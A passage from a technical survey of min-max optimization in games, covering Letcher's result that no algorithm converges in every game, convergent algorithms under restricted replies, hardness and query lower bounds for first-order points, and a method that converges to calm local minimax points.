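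The proof that strict minima are stable used the objective as a Lyapunov function. Letcher's games have no function that can replace it. While a reasonable algorithm is still moving and its path stays bounded, no continuous function that is bounded below can decrease at every step. This also explains why neither network's loss in a GAN is a useful guide to image quality, a practical difficulty that Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues note.

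### What remains possible

These games have two parameters and are specially designed. Letcher leaves open whether the same cycling occurs in GANs or in agents that learn together, where minima with large basins might prevent it. The theorem rules out a guarantee for all games, but a method could still succeed in a particular game. Letcher also suggests that we may have to accept some cycles as solutions.

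Restricting the game or weakening the goal can restore a guarantee. *A Convergent and Dimension-Independent First-Order Algorithm for Min-Max Optimization* (Keswani, Mangoubi and colleagues, 2021) lets player 2 reply by following any path along which f keeps rising, even far from its current position. The algorithm proposes a random move for player 1, lets player 2 climb, and normally keeps the move only if f ends up lower than before. For bounded, smooth f, it reaches an approximate equilibrium under these replies from any start, and the number of gradient evaluations does not depend on the number of parameters. Such an equilibrium need not be a critical point, because player 2's reply can jump when x changes slightly.

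Another weak goal is a first-order Nash point, where neither player can lower its loss to first order by moving alone within its allowed set. Such points exist in zero-sum games if each player has its own closed, bounded and convex set of choices. The condition has limited relevance because the strict maximum at the centre of the ring also satisfies it.

Even these points are hard to find. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) proves that finding them is PPAD-hard when each variable ranges over its own interval. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, show that a closely related task, finding an approximate rest point of gradient descent-ascent, is CLS-hard even when each player controls a single number. These results, like the earlier ones for a single loss, allow exponentially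 small tolerances.

A third result also covers ordinary tolerances. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) shows that an algorithm that can only evaluate f and its gradient needs a number of evaluations exponential in 1/ε or in the number of variables to find an approximate first-order point with tolerance ε. With one smooth loss, on the order of 1/ε² gradient steps are enough in any number of dimensions. The exponential bound is for the worst case, and GAN losses may be easier.

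Conditions that guarantee fast convergence with one loss can also fail to guarantee convergence when learners minimise different losses. Letcher cites a proof that certain algorithms converge in zero-sum games when both players satisfy a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. But *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics* (2026) shows that such conditions do not ensure that descent-ascent dynamics converge in general.

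The most encouraging recent result is for a method that combines gradients with direct comparisons of function values. *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (2026) studies calm local minimax points, where player 2 can protect itself with a reply at most proportional in size to player 1's move. The method converges locally to every such point where the full Hessian of f is invertible, including the origin when f = xy, which ordinary descent-ascent steps always move away from. If every critical point has an invertible Hessian and at least one is calm local minimax, the method almost surely converges to a calm local minimax point from any start. The game with the ring meets the first condition but not the second, because its only critical point is a minimum in y, where player 2 wants a maximum.
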